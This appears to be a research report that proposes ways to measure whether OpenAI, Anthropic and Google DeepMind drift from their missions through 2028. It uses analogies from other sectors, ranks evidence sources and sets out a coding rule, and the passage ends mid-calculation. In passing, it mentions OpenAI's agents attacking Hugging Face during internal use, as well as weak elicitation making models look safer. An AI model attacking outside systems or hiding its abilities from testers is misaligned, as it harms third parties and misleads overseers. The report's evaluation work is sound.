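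Total margin, or net income as a share of revenue, rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and 0.4 points at the control hospitals, Healio (2014) reported. The 1.8-point difference (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 3.1) is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers found no link between conversion and the quality of care, death rates or the proportion of poor or minority patients. Jha concluded that the question of for-profit or non-profit status "is a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014).

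The matched controls make this stronger evidence than most of the microfinance research, and the outcomes are closer to what people care about than loan size. But Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals that switch to for-profit status do not harm patient care* describes the converting hospitals as having struggled as non-profits. If the alternative for some of them was cutting services or closing, new owners with money may have prevented harm that would otherwise have shown up. Two years is also a short time to see a hospital's priorities change.

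Older studies were less reassuring. Those using 1990s data generally linked conversion to higher margins and higher mortality, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* Medicine, regulation and the types of hospital that convert may have changed since. Conversion can also cause harm outside the hospital itself, for example if it stops treating unprofitable patients and they turn to neighbouring hospitals. The Commonwealth Fund's *A Statistical Analysis of the Impact of Nonprofit Hospital Conversions* (2001) therefore examined surrounding communities as well as individual hospitals.

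Lenders may have changed when hospitals did not because lenders have more freedom. A lender chooses its customers and decides how much to lend them, while a hospital is bound by doctors' professional standards and public insurance rules whoever owns it. Non-profit hospitals may also have behaved commercially long before they converted, leaving little to change. If freedom explains the difference, AI labs look more like lenders, since they write many of their own rules and choose which customers to accept.

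### Companies with a public benefit purpose

Benefit companies are the closest legal match to the labs, particularly Anthropic, but the evidence about them is the thinnest. A benefit corporation is a type of company in state law, and the public benefit corporation is one form of it. A certified B Corp, by contrast, is a company of any legal form that has passed the social and environmental standards of the non-profit B Lab. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations in public records but found no comprehensive public list for Delaware, which is probably one of the main centres.

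Very few public benefit corporations have listed their shares. Laureate Education, which runs universities, was the only one before 2020. About a dozen more followed within 18 months, including the egg producer Vital Farms and the insurer Lemonade, according to ImpactAlpha's *A stock market test for stakeholder capitalism*. Dammann's *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) identified 19 that were or had been publicly traded, excluding shell companies created to merge with other firms. Dammann matched each with 20 ordinary companies of similar size and compared their charters, the founding documents that set out shareholders' and directors' powers.

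Some of the 19 companies had added several provisions to protect their social purpose, some had added none, and most fell in between. Companies advised by law firms with more relevant experience were more likely to have such provisions, so weak charters may partly reflect lawyers' inexperience. Charters show how easily a company could drift, but finding out whether it did would require comparing its conduct before and after it listed, and most of the 19 had been public for only a few years when Dammann wrote.

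Public benefit corporation status alone is weak protection. *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Solomon, 2021) argues that it adds little beyond requiring a company to name a social purpose. Delaware has also made the status easier to adopt and to drop. In 2020 it cut the shareholder vote needed to become a public benefit corporation from two-thirds to a simple majority, according to the law firm Mintz (2021). Kiplinger's *What Are Public Benefit Corporations (PBCs)?* notes that a majority can also vote to leave. Anthropic's trust and founder share are much stronger than these defaults, so the 19 companies are an imperfect guide to Anthropic.

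Becoming a public benefit corporation does seem to attract money. In *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) assembled data on all Delaware public benefit corporations and found that they raised venture capital at twice the rate of ordinary companies, partly because some investors wanted social as well as financial returns. Investment fell after states adopted policies against investing on environmental and social grounds. A company that relies on sympathetic investors can therefore lose them because of politics, even if its own conduct hasn't changed.

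Drift is no easier to count among companies sold to larger groups. B Lab has published a list of certified companies owned by publicly traded groups, including about two dozen owned by the French food company Danone. These companies kept or gained certification under a large commercial owner. But a company that lost its certification after a sale would drop off such a list, so the list can't show what proportion kept it, and relying on it would make drift look rarer than it is.

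### What carries over to AI labs

The most useful lesson from microfinance is that high costs, as well as the desire for profit, can push an organisation towards richer customers. AI labs face the same pressure from the cost of computing power. Even if a lab kept its investors' returns modest, it could still need richer customers to cover that cost.

The idea of cross-subsidy also applies to AI labs. If a lab's revenue from large companies grows faster than its number of free users, its average customer becomes richer, just as a lender's average loan rises. The change would count as drift only if the lab neglected the people it had promised to serve or took on work it had promised to avoid.

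Mersland and his colleagues found that lenders normally began to change three to five years before they became banks and kept changing for at least five years afterwards. By the end of 2028, only about three years will have passed since OpenAI's restructuring and two since Anthropic's listing. A comparison that runs from the date of the legal change to 2028 could therefore miss both earlier and later drift.

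The founders' wealth and the small number of labs also have no good parallel. At the offer price, the shares of Anthropic's seven co-founders were worth more than 300 times the $450 million fortune that made Compartamos controversial. Nobody knows whether temptation grows in proportion to the money, and founders who are already that rich might care less about the next billion. With only three labs, a single chief executive's departure could decide the result, whereas unusual cases tend to cancel out among 237 hospitals.

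Regulators helped push down converted lenders' interest rates, but also imposed some of the paperwork that excluded poor clients. In health care, public programmes are a major customer and also set rules. Jeurissen, Kruse and colleagues (2020), in *For-Profit Hospitals Have Thrived Because of Generous Public Reimbursement Schemes*, attribute the growth of for-profit hospitals to public payments, not greater efficiency. But those payments buy medical treatment, which is what hospitals promised to provide. None of the studies of lenders, hospitals or benefit companies examined pressure like the Pentagon's on Anthropic to give up limits the company saw as part of its mission.

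The harms also differ in how often they occur. The hospital study covered more than 1.8 million patients at the converting hospitals, enough to detect a moderate rise in deaths. The worst failures that AI labs warn about would be rare and might happen only once. A lab could therefore weaken its safeguards for years and, with luck, cause no visible harm, so a short clean record would be less reassuring than the hospitals' results.

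### Can these cases supply a base rate?

The studies can't be used to calculate a base rate, meaning how often drift occurred in comparable past cases, because they don't list cases and record whether each organisation drifted.

| Group | Cases | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated microfinance lenders (Mersland and Strøm) | 379 | Average loan over time | No growth |
| Non-profit lenders that became for-profit (Wagenaar) | 43 | Loans relative to income, share of women | Larger loans, fewer women |
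| Non-profit lenders that became shareholder firms (D'Espallier and colleagues) | 66 | Average loan before and after | Rose from $566 to $1,368 |
| Hospitals that became for-profit (Joynt, Orav and Jha) | 237 | Quality, deaths, share of poor patients | No measurable difference |
| Listed public benefit corporations (Dammann) | 19 | Protections in charters | Wide variation |

Every result about conduct is an average, which doesn't show how many organisations changed. Suppose that loans at 43 converted lenders grew by 30 per cent on average, and that growth above 25 per cent counts as drift. If loans grew by 30 per cent at every lender, the rate of drift is 100 per cent. If they grew by 129 per cent at 10 lenders and not at all at the other 33, the average is still 30 per cent but the rate of drift is 23 per cent. The hospital result has the same problem, because improvements at some hospitals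 could offset declines at a few others.

The definitions of drift also differ. As Serrano-Cinca and colleagues point out, a researcher can compare a lender with a general social goal or with its own stated mission, and most microfinance studies use the general goal. A lender that never promised to focus on women could therefore count as drifting without having broken its word. For the AI labs, the standard is what each lab has claimed.

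This record doesn't support a defensible percentage for AI labs. It does give reason not to assume either that profit-seeking destroys a mission (the hospital conversions) or that a good purpose survives a change of ownership (the converted lenders). Microfinance could eventually provide a base rate, since the studies by Wagenaar and by D'Espallier and colleagues had figures for individual lenders over several years. Someone could set a threshold for drift in advance, allow for rising local incomes, and count how many of the converted lenders crossed it.

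## Which records could show drift, and what does each miss?

Signed contracts are the most direct evidence of what a lab does for the armed forces, but the public may wait more than a year to see them. Mission statements and policies are available immediately, but they record only what a lab promises. Company filings, safety tests, staffing, research papers and outside scorecards fall between these two in directness and delay. Any of these records can make a lab look better or worse than it is, and some of the evidence about 2028 will not appear until 2029 or 2030.

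### Published promises

Mission statements, usage policies and safety frameworks set the standard for judging conduct. An assessor will need the versions in force when the test window opens on 1 January 2027. Labs can change a web page without announcing it, so saving dated copies that day is safest. The copies should include OpenAI's one-sentence mission, its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

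Leaders also make promises outside these documents. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Dario Amodei said the company would pace the training and release of its models for as long as it took to be confident they were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." His promise goes further than Anthropic's policy, which promises a delay in only two situations. If Anthropic released a dangerous model because a careless rival was close behind, it could comply with its policy and still break Amodei's promise. An assessor therefore has to decide in advance which texts count as commitments.

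Policies appear online as soon as a lab adopts them, but tax returns appear much later. OpenAI signed its return for 2024 in November 2025. On the same schedule, its return for 2028 will appear around November 2029.

A lab can make its texts look better by replacing a specific promise with a vague one before the promise becomes inconvenient. Texts can also mislead unintentionally. OpenAI's tax returns showed that new wording can suggest a change of direction where there may be none, and that old wording can remain after the facts have changed.

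### Government contracts

Outsiders learn about military contracts from Pentagon announcements, lawsuits, leaks and the extracts that labs choose to publish. The baseline is the four contracts of July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and the agreements with eight companies for classified networks, which the Pentagon announced in May 2026.

Prototype agreements are hard to follow partly because they fall outside the standard procurement rules, and all four were too small to require the Pentagon to notify Congress. Both sides expect to revise the work, so the original contract soon becomes a poor guide to it. The government also redacted its descriptions of later additions. A lab's models can also reach the armed forces through another company, as Claude did through Palantir, and the lab may then not be a party to the main contract.

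Even less of the classified work is public. When The Intercept published the documents, it had received OpenAI's contract for classified networks but was still waiting for the other labs' equivalents.

The Pentagon announced the original contracts on 14 July 2025, and The Intercept published them after a lawsuit on 8 September 2026, almost 14 months later. The same release included OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which was just over six months old. If the longer delay applied to contracts signed during the test window, only those signed before early November 2027 would be public by the end of 2028. With the shorter delay, the cut-off would be late June 2028. Terms agreed in December 2028 could stay secret until 2030, and without another lawsuit they might never become public.

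Labs can influence what the public sees by publishing favourable clauses, as OpenAI did, or by claiming commercial confidentiality for others. Contract documents can also exaggerate drift. OpenAI's award had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon initially committed less than $2 million. Even an official release may not contain the final text. In the dispute over "minimal refusal rates", Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, told Biddle there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract.

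A contract can also hide drift. It may clearly forbid mass surveillance even when nobody outside the Pentagon can check whether the armed forces comply.

### Company filings

As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish its accounts every quarter. The current baseline is its amended share filing of 2 November 2026, which gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47 per cent from the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. A New York Times tally put its computing agreements at no more than $807 billion, and The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that some of them are conditional. Anyone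 tracking the commitments to 2028 will have to count them the same way each time.

Filings also show whom a lab serves. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, up from more than 950 a year earlier. Comparing that growth with the number of free users would show whether Anthropic was moving towards richer customers, as the microfinance lenders did.

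Accounting choices can make the same finances look very different. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of the net loss was a $72.4 billion charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. A critic could cite the net loss as evidence that Anthropic was desperate for money, and a defender could cite the adjusted profit in response.

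Accounting rules have no standard line for spending on AI safety. If a lab volunteered a figure, it could raise the total by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work, including the filters that keep its product within the law.

The style of a filing can also mislead. thezvi thinks Anthropic, writing for investors, played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A reader who compared the prospectus with Amodei's essays might mistake the change of audience for drift. But The Indian Express reports that the filing also disclosed a delay in training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Such a disclosure can make a company look more restrained than it was, since outsiders can't tell whether the model was otherwise ready to train.

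Because of legal liability, companies word their filings more carefully than most of their other statements. Anthropic warned a court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but in its prospectus, Reuters reported, it says only that it "may experience material revenue losses". Later financial statements may show the size of any loss.

Anthropic published its third-quarter figures 33 days after the quarter ended. If it keeps a similar schedule, its figures for seven of the eight quarters in the test window will be public by 31 December 2028. The figures for the last quarter and the annual report for 2028 will follow in 2029.

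OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts. According to The Paypers, Reuters' sources said OpenAI had told investors in October 2026 that its annualised revenue was $50 billion. OpenAI declined to comment. Alphabet's accounts cover the whole of Google, so they reveal little about DeepMind's choices. Unless OpenAI goes public, filings will support a detailed judgement of only one of the three mission-driven labs.

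### Safety tests at each release

When labs release an important model, they usually publish a "system card", a report on its abilities, limits and safety tests. The card normally appears on release day, so this record has almost no delay. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine AI companies, offers a rough baseline. It gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for assessing risks, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. OpenAI came slightly ahead because it ran a wider range of tests and used more varied outside testers.

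A better baseline would list, for each major model, which dangerous abilities the lab tested, who did the testing and how long they had. It should also record elicitation, meaning how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full abilities. A lab can make a model look safer by asking a dangerous question once and recording a refusal, when a determined user would ask it in many different ways. Controlled trials that compare people with and without the model's help are harder to skew in this way, but cost more.

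Comparing the length of system cards could suggest drift where there is none, because a short card may reflect a minor update. A long card can be just as misleading if no test result would have stopped the release. The best evidence in a card is a test that led the lab to delay or restrict the model.

System cards also miss labs' internal use of models before release, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If a lab withholds a model, it may never publish a card for it. A record based only on releases could therefore omit GPT-6.1 Astra, one of the better examples of restraint in 2026.

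### Staff and departures

Outsiders have to piece together how many people work on safety from company statements, professional profiles and news reports. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, a page Anthropic published in October 2026. The Future of Life Institute also asks companies about their safety teams. Five of the nine companies answered its latest survey, including all three mission-driven labs. xAI did not answer, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

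The public baseline consists mostly of events, such as OpenAI closing its superalignment team and dismissing three safety employees, and the resignations at Google. Events are a poor substitute for rates because they don't show whether safety researchers are leaving faster than other staff. Suppose a lab employs 200 safety researchers and 20 leave in a year, while 180 of its 1,800 other employees leave. The 20 departures would produce many worrying headlines, even though both groups lost 10 per cent of their people.

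Well-known researchers often announce their departure within days. Others say nothing, sometimes because they have agreed not to criticise their former employer. The Future of Life Institute says that Meta actively enforces such an agreement. A lab could also make its safety team look larger by changing the job titles of people whose work stays the same.

Anthropic's listing will make departures especially hard to interpret. Most existing shareholders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days, a period that ends in mid-May 2027. If many newly rich employees then leave, their departures could be mistaken for a loss of faith in the mission when the main cause was money. Before that date, unhappy employees may stay because their shares are valuable, so few departures would be an equally unreliable sign. Comparing safety staff with everyone else at the same lab would remove part of this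 problem, and exit letters that give reasons would help with the rest.

### What the labs choose to research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examines what companies publish about safety. Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They identified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research.

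They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", then used a language model to check the matches and sort them into eight categories. They split credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. The companies' papers were far more influential as measured by citations, with about 120,000 in total against 79,000 for the universities' papers.

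Safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with risks in areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six looked at how models influence people's behaviour, and none of those examined addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

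Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" risks that arise once people are using a model. The 4 per cent figure doesn't fully support this. It is a share of all generative AI papers, and safety research of every kind made up only 16 per cent of those. The universities' figure was only modestly higher, at 6 per cent. The keyword search was also narrow. For medicine, it looked for hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients. In a separate check, language models estimated that 15 to 35 per cent of the testing papers dealt substantially with models in use, with little difference between companies and universities.

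The data have other faults. The main table of company and university papers adds up to 8,261, not 9,439. The citation counts leave out an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, so they understate OpenAI's influence. The researchers also did not collect papers from Meta's website.

Even if the companies neglect these risks, this is weak evidence of mission drift, because a lab that promised to prevent catastrophes is following its mission when it studies alignment. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy focused on existential risk, but counting papers can't distinguish their effects. A fall in publications between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, is more relevant. Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind may be withholding research for competitive reasons as it turns from a research lab into the maker of Gemini.

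The count is more than 18 months out of date, and an assessor would have to repeat it for 2027 and 2028. A lab could improve its result by splitting one project into several papers or by adding the word "safety" to an abstract. A lab could also appear to drift because it published less to keep dangerous methods secret, as OpenAI's Charter said the company might. The count could miss a cut in safety researchers' computing power if the lab published more papers.

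### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about the safety, security and trustworthiness of their AI. Nine others joined later, but xAI did not. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on whether they had kept these commitments.

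They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for example, it had to identify the team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using evidence up to 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

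The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 76.7 per cent. Meta, a comparison lab, scored 66.7 per cent, and Apple came last with 13.3 per cent. Every company reported what its models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues point out that the market already rewards companies for advertising their models' abilities.

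The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average score is 17 per cent in the paper's summary but 22.9 per cent in its results section, because Palantir's score is zero in one part of the paper and 100 per cent in another.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues used no leaks, journalism or outside analysis, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company that protected its weights well could score zero if it kept the details secret to avoid helping thieves. The researchers defend this as fair because each company controls what it publishes, but a company can also raise its score by writing more about what it already does.

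Companies could earn some points without taking any action. Many that generated no images or sound received full marks on the four indicators for marking such content as AI-generated, which were worth 13 per cent of the total. Wang and colleagues also credited good steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

OpenAI's first place shows how little such a score may reveal about drift. During 2024, the last year the evidence covers, OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use and closed its superalignment team. The White House commitments did not mention military work, so dropping the ban could not affect the score. OpenAI lost the point for empowering its trust and safety team, but that was one of 30 points.

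The scoring covers a single date, so it provides a baseline but cannot show change. Wang and colleagues published their scores with reasons and sources, so others could repeat the exercise for 2028. Their paper appeared in August 2025, more than seven months after the evidence ended. With a similar delay, results for 2028 would appear in mid-2029. They also praise a web page where Anthropic lists the actions it has taken on each of its voluntary commitments. Repeating the study would be much easier if every lab kept such a page.

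### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published its index four times, so it is more useful for tracking change. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum magazine, gives results from the first edition. The table compares them with the two latest editions.

| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score |
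|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |

For the latest edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Each graded the areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area scores. The scores use the American grade scale, on which a C+ begins at 2.3.

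OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so its fall from C+ to C may reflect a very small change. The latest edition also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new, so a company's grade could fall even if its conduct stayed the same. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether the reviewers agreed or one harsh reviewer lowered the result.

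Overall grades can also hide drift. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. Yet Anthropic kept its C+ and Meta's grade rose, because good marks elsewhere can offset a broken or weakened promise. Grades for individual areas may be more informative. Fortune (2025) reported that every company received a D or an F in the winter edition for its plans to control extremely capable AI. The best grade in that area in summer 2026 was a D+.

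The institute also campaigns on AI. Companies score higher on one indicator if they answer the institute's survey, and on another if they endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A lab could reasonably decline to endorse the call and still keep all its promises. The expert panel gives the index some independence, but the institute chose the experts and the indicators.

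The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, often can't distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure, and may undervalue a good safety culture that leaves few documents. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. Labs can raise their grades by publishing policies and answering the survey, without changing their decisions.

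The latest edition appeared in July 2026 but used evidence only up to 3 June, so it missed the attack on Hugging Face, the training pauses and the release of GPT-6 Astra. An edition published at the end of 2028 would similarly miss the last weeks of the test window. There may also be no scorecards left by then. AI Lab Watch, an independent tracker that the institute draws on, was last up to date in September 2025.

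### Ranking the records

The ranking below reflects how directly each record bears on what a lab does, not how easy it is to obtain. Contracts come first because they bind a lab to particular work. Safety tests come next because they precede a decision to release a model, although labs mostly report the results themselves. Published promises come last as evidence of conduct, but drift cannot be judged without them.

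| Rank | Record | What it reveals about conduct | Likely delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government contracts | Work the lab agreed to do and limits it obtained | 6 to 14 months in the 2026 release, sometimes indefinite | How the armed forces use the model |
| 2 | Safety tests at release | Checks made before a launch, and any restrictions that followed | Almost none | Internal use and models never released |
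| 3 | Company filings | Sources of revenue, spending and financial commitments | About a month for a quarter | Safety spending, and any filings from OpenAI |
| 4 | Staff and departures | Who does the work and who leaves | Days for well-known people, otherwise unpredictable | Reasons for leaving, and normal turnover |
| 5 | Research output | Subjects the lab chooses to publish on | Months or more | Unpublished work and its share of computing power |
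| 6 | Outside scorecards | Other people's judgement of mostly public evidence | One to eight months after the evidence ends | Conduct that companies don't disclose |
| 7 | Published promises | What the lab says it will do | None online, almost a year for tax returns | Whether the lab does it |

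## How could the records be turned into a test for the end of 2028?

An outsider could compare each lab's conduct in 2027 and 2028 with its position at the end of 2026 on five dimensions: its stated purpose, its rules of use, its finances, its people and research, and the sacrifices it makes. Under the test proposed here, a lab has drifted if it has moved away from its mission on at least three. Other thresholds could be reasonable, but people should choose one before anyone knows the results.

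### Labs, dates and evidence

The test covers three mission-driven labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Meta and xAI as comparison labs. Coders, the people who classify the evidence, judge each mission-driven lab against its own published commitments. For Google DeepMind, they also count Google's decisions about the lab's models.

The baseline is 31 December 2026, and the test window runs from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028. Only conduct during the window counts, but coders may use evidence published up to 30 June 2029. Anthropic should have published its annual report for 2028 by then. If contracts become public as quickly as OpenAI's amendment of February 2026 did, coders will also be able to see those signed by mid-December 2028. If contracts take 14 months to become public, coders will miss any signed after April 2028. If later evidence contradicts a result, the coders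 should publish a correction and leave the original result visible.

Coders also use the cut-off to decide whether a change is lasting. A new text, ownership arrangement or staffing level counts as lasting if it was in place on 31 December 2028 and the lab had not reversed it by 30 June 2029.

### Coding the five dimensions

Coders mark each dimension as moving away from the mission, unchanged or moving towards it. A dimension that reaches neither threshold in the table is unchanged. If the evidence is too thin to decide, they write "unknown".

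| Dimension | What coders compare | Away from the mission | Towards the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Mission statement, charter and the legal powers that protect them | The lab removes a promise outsiders could check, or weakens a body that can enforce the purpose, without an equally strict replacement | The lab adds such a promise or power and removes none |
| Rules of use | Usage policy, safety framework and published contract terms | The lab permits a use or release that its baseline rules forbade | The lab forbids a use or release it used to allow, and loosens nothing |
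| Money | Income, and the share of profits or equity reserved for public benefit | The lab knowingly earns at least 1 per cent of annual revenue from work its baseline commitments excluded, or the reserved share falls by a quarter | The reserved share rises by a quarter, with no such income |
| People and research | Safety's share of technical staff, safety's share of published papers, and the days outside testers get with major models before release | At least two of the three fall by a quarter, or safety reviewers lose the power to delay a release | At least two rise by a quarter, and reviewers keep their power |
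| Costly actions | Decisions in which keeping a commitment would cost 1 per cent of annual revenue, 30 days' delay to a leading model, or a whole class of customers | The lab gives up more commitments than it keeps | The lab keeps more than it gives up |

A company's stated purpose counts as unchanged if the wording is new but the promises are the same. Repeating a promise doesn't count as a change either. The Los Angeles Times found the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in Anthropic's 318-page prospectus, and the company could have doubled that number without promising anything more.

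When coders score a lab's usage rules, a new ban doesn't make up for the loss of an old one on a different subject. Otherwise a lab could lift its ban on weapons and make up for it by banning something no customer wants to do. This makes it easier for a lab to be scored as moving away from its mission than towards it, but coders can't record drift based on wording alone.

Revenue growth is not in itself mission drift, because a lab can sell more while keeping its promises. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Without the word "knowingly" in the money rule, Anthropic would already exceed the 1 per cent limit, because it estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*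 (2026) suggests that these customers probably include other AI labs training their models on Claude's answers. If Anthropic identified such customers and kept serving them, coders should count the income.

The reserved share at OpenAI is the Foundation's stake of about 26 per cent. At Anthropic, it is the roughly 847 million shares issued to a public benefit subsidiary, which amount to just under 5 per cent of the company, according to Mint. Setting the threshold at a fall of a quarter from the current stake leaves room for ordinary dilution. If OpenAI listed and new investors received a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake would fall to about 23.4 per cent. It would have to fall to 19.5 per cent to meet the threshold.

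The people and research rule requires two of the three measures to fall because one can fall by chance. Suppose a lab publishes 200 papers a year and each has a 16 per cent chance of being about safety, which gives an average of 32 safety papers a year. Even if the lab's priorities stay the same, that number will fall by eight or more, a quarter of the average, from one year to the next about one time in seven. If all three measures varied this much, independently of each other, at least two would fall by a quarter or more about one time in 18. The staffing measure needs a baseline that no lab publishes. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could help establish one early in 2027.

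For costly actions, coders estimate the cost from what the lab knew when it decided. They shouldn't rely on the lab's figure alone, especially if the lab prepared it for a court, as Anthropic did with its forecast of multibillion-dollar losses. One per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue is about $680 million at its sales rate for the third quarter of 2026. Losing a $200 million Pentagon contract would fall short of that threshold, but losing defence contractors as customers would qualify as losing a whole class of customers. A halt doesn't count if it only contains the lab's own accident. Anthropic's six-week delay would pass the 30-day threshold, but OpenAI's 11-day pause would be too short.

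### The decision rule

A lab meets the test for drift if

A ≥ 3 and T ≤ 1

where A is the number of dimensions on which it moved away from its mission and T is the number on which it moved towards it. Only stated purpose and rules of use concern wording, so at least one of the three must be money, people and research, or costly actions. A lab that rewrote all its policies and changed nothing else would score two. Three moves away and two towards count as a mixed result.

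A lab should not get a clean result by keeping information secret. If at least two of the three conduct dimensions (money, people and research, and costly actions) are unknown, and the lab has not already met the test, coders report "insufficient evidence".

Coders report their findings on defence, commerce and safety effort separately before they give any total. The table uses two invented labs to show why.

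| Result | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Lifts its ban on weapons work, earns 3 per cent of revenue from it, and gives up a promise to avoid being excluded by a government | No change |
| Commercial | No change | Share reserved for public benefit falls by a third |
| Safety effort | No change | Drops a required test before release; safety staff and testing time fall by 40 per cent |
| Total | Three moves away | Three moves away |

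Both labs have drifted from what they promised, but in very different ways. A reader who believes arming a democracy benefits the public might welcome what Lab A did and still worry about Lab B.

### Comparing with labs that have no safety mission

A mission-driven lab may change because the whole industry is changing. To estimate how much of its change is its own, coders subtract the average change at the comparison labs over the same period, a method economists call difference in differences:

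Extra change = (M₂₀₂₈ − M₂₀₂₆) − (C₂₀₂₈ − C₂₀₂₆)

M is the mission-driven lab's figure and C is the comparison labs' average. The following figures for safety's share of technical staff are invented.

| Lab | 2026 | 2028 | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-driven lab | 16% | 10% | −6 | −38% |
| Comparison lab X | 9% | 8% | −1 | −11% |
| Comparison lab Y | 7% | 4% | −3 | −43% |
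| Average of X and Y | 8% | 6% | −2 | −25% |

The mission-driven lab's figure fell by 6 percentage points and the rest of the industry's fell by 2, so the extra change is −6 − (−2) = −4 percentage points. But Lab Y lost a larger fraction of its safety staff than the mission-driven lab did, because it had fewer to begin with. Coders should therefore publish each change both in percentage points and as a fraction of the starting figure, with a separate result for each comparison lab.

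The calculation assumes that, without its mission, the mission-driven lab would have changed as the others did. With only Meta and xAI for comparison, one unusual decision at either could distort the result. The method also works badly if labs influence each other. For example, if Meta copied a safeguard from Anthropic, Anthropic would look worse by comparison, even though it had made the industry safer.

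Coders should apply the subtraction only to numbers, such as staff shares and testing days, because Meta and xAI have no founding safety mission to drift from. The result helps explain drift, but it isn't a reason to excuse it.

### Would two coders agree?

Two people should code the evidence separately and give a source and a quotation for every code, as the scorers did in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. Those scorers refined their criteria as they worked, and found that vague wording in the commitments caused much of their disagreement. Coders judging drift should refine their criteria on past cases, then leave them unchanged from before the test period starts.

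The percentage of codes on which two people agree is a flattering measure, because they would sometimes agree even if both were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of codes the coders agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders judge three labs on five dimensions, which gives 15 codes.

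| | Coder B: away | Coder B: unchanged | Coder B: towards | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: away | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Coder A: unchanged | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Coder A: towards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total for B | 6 | 7 | 2 | 15 |

They agree on 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 codes, so pₒ is 0.80. To find pₑ, multiply each coder's totals for the same code, add the results and divide by 15 squared:

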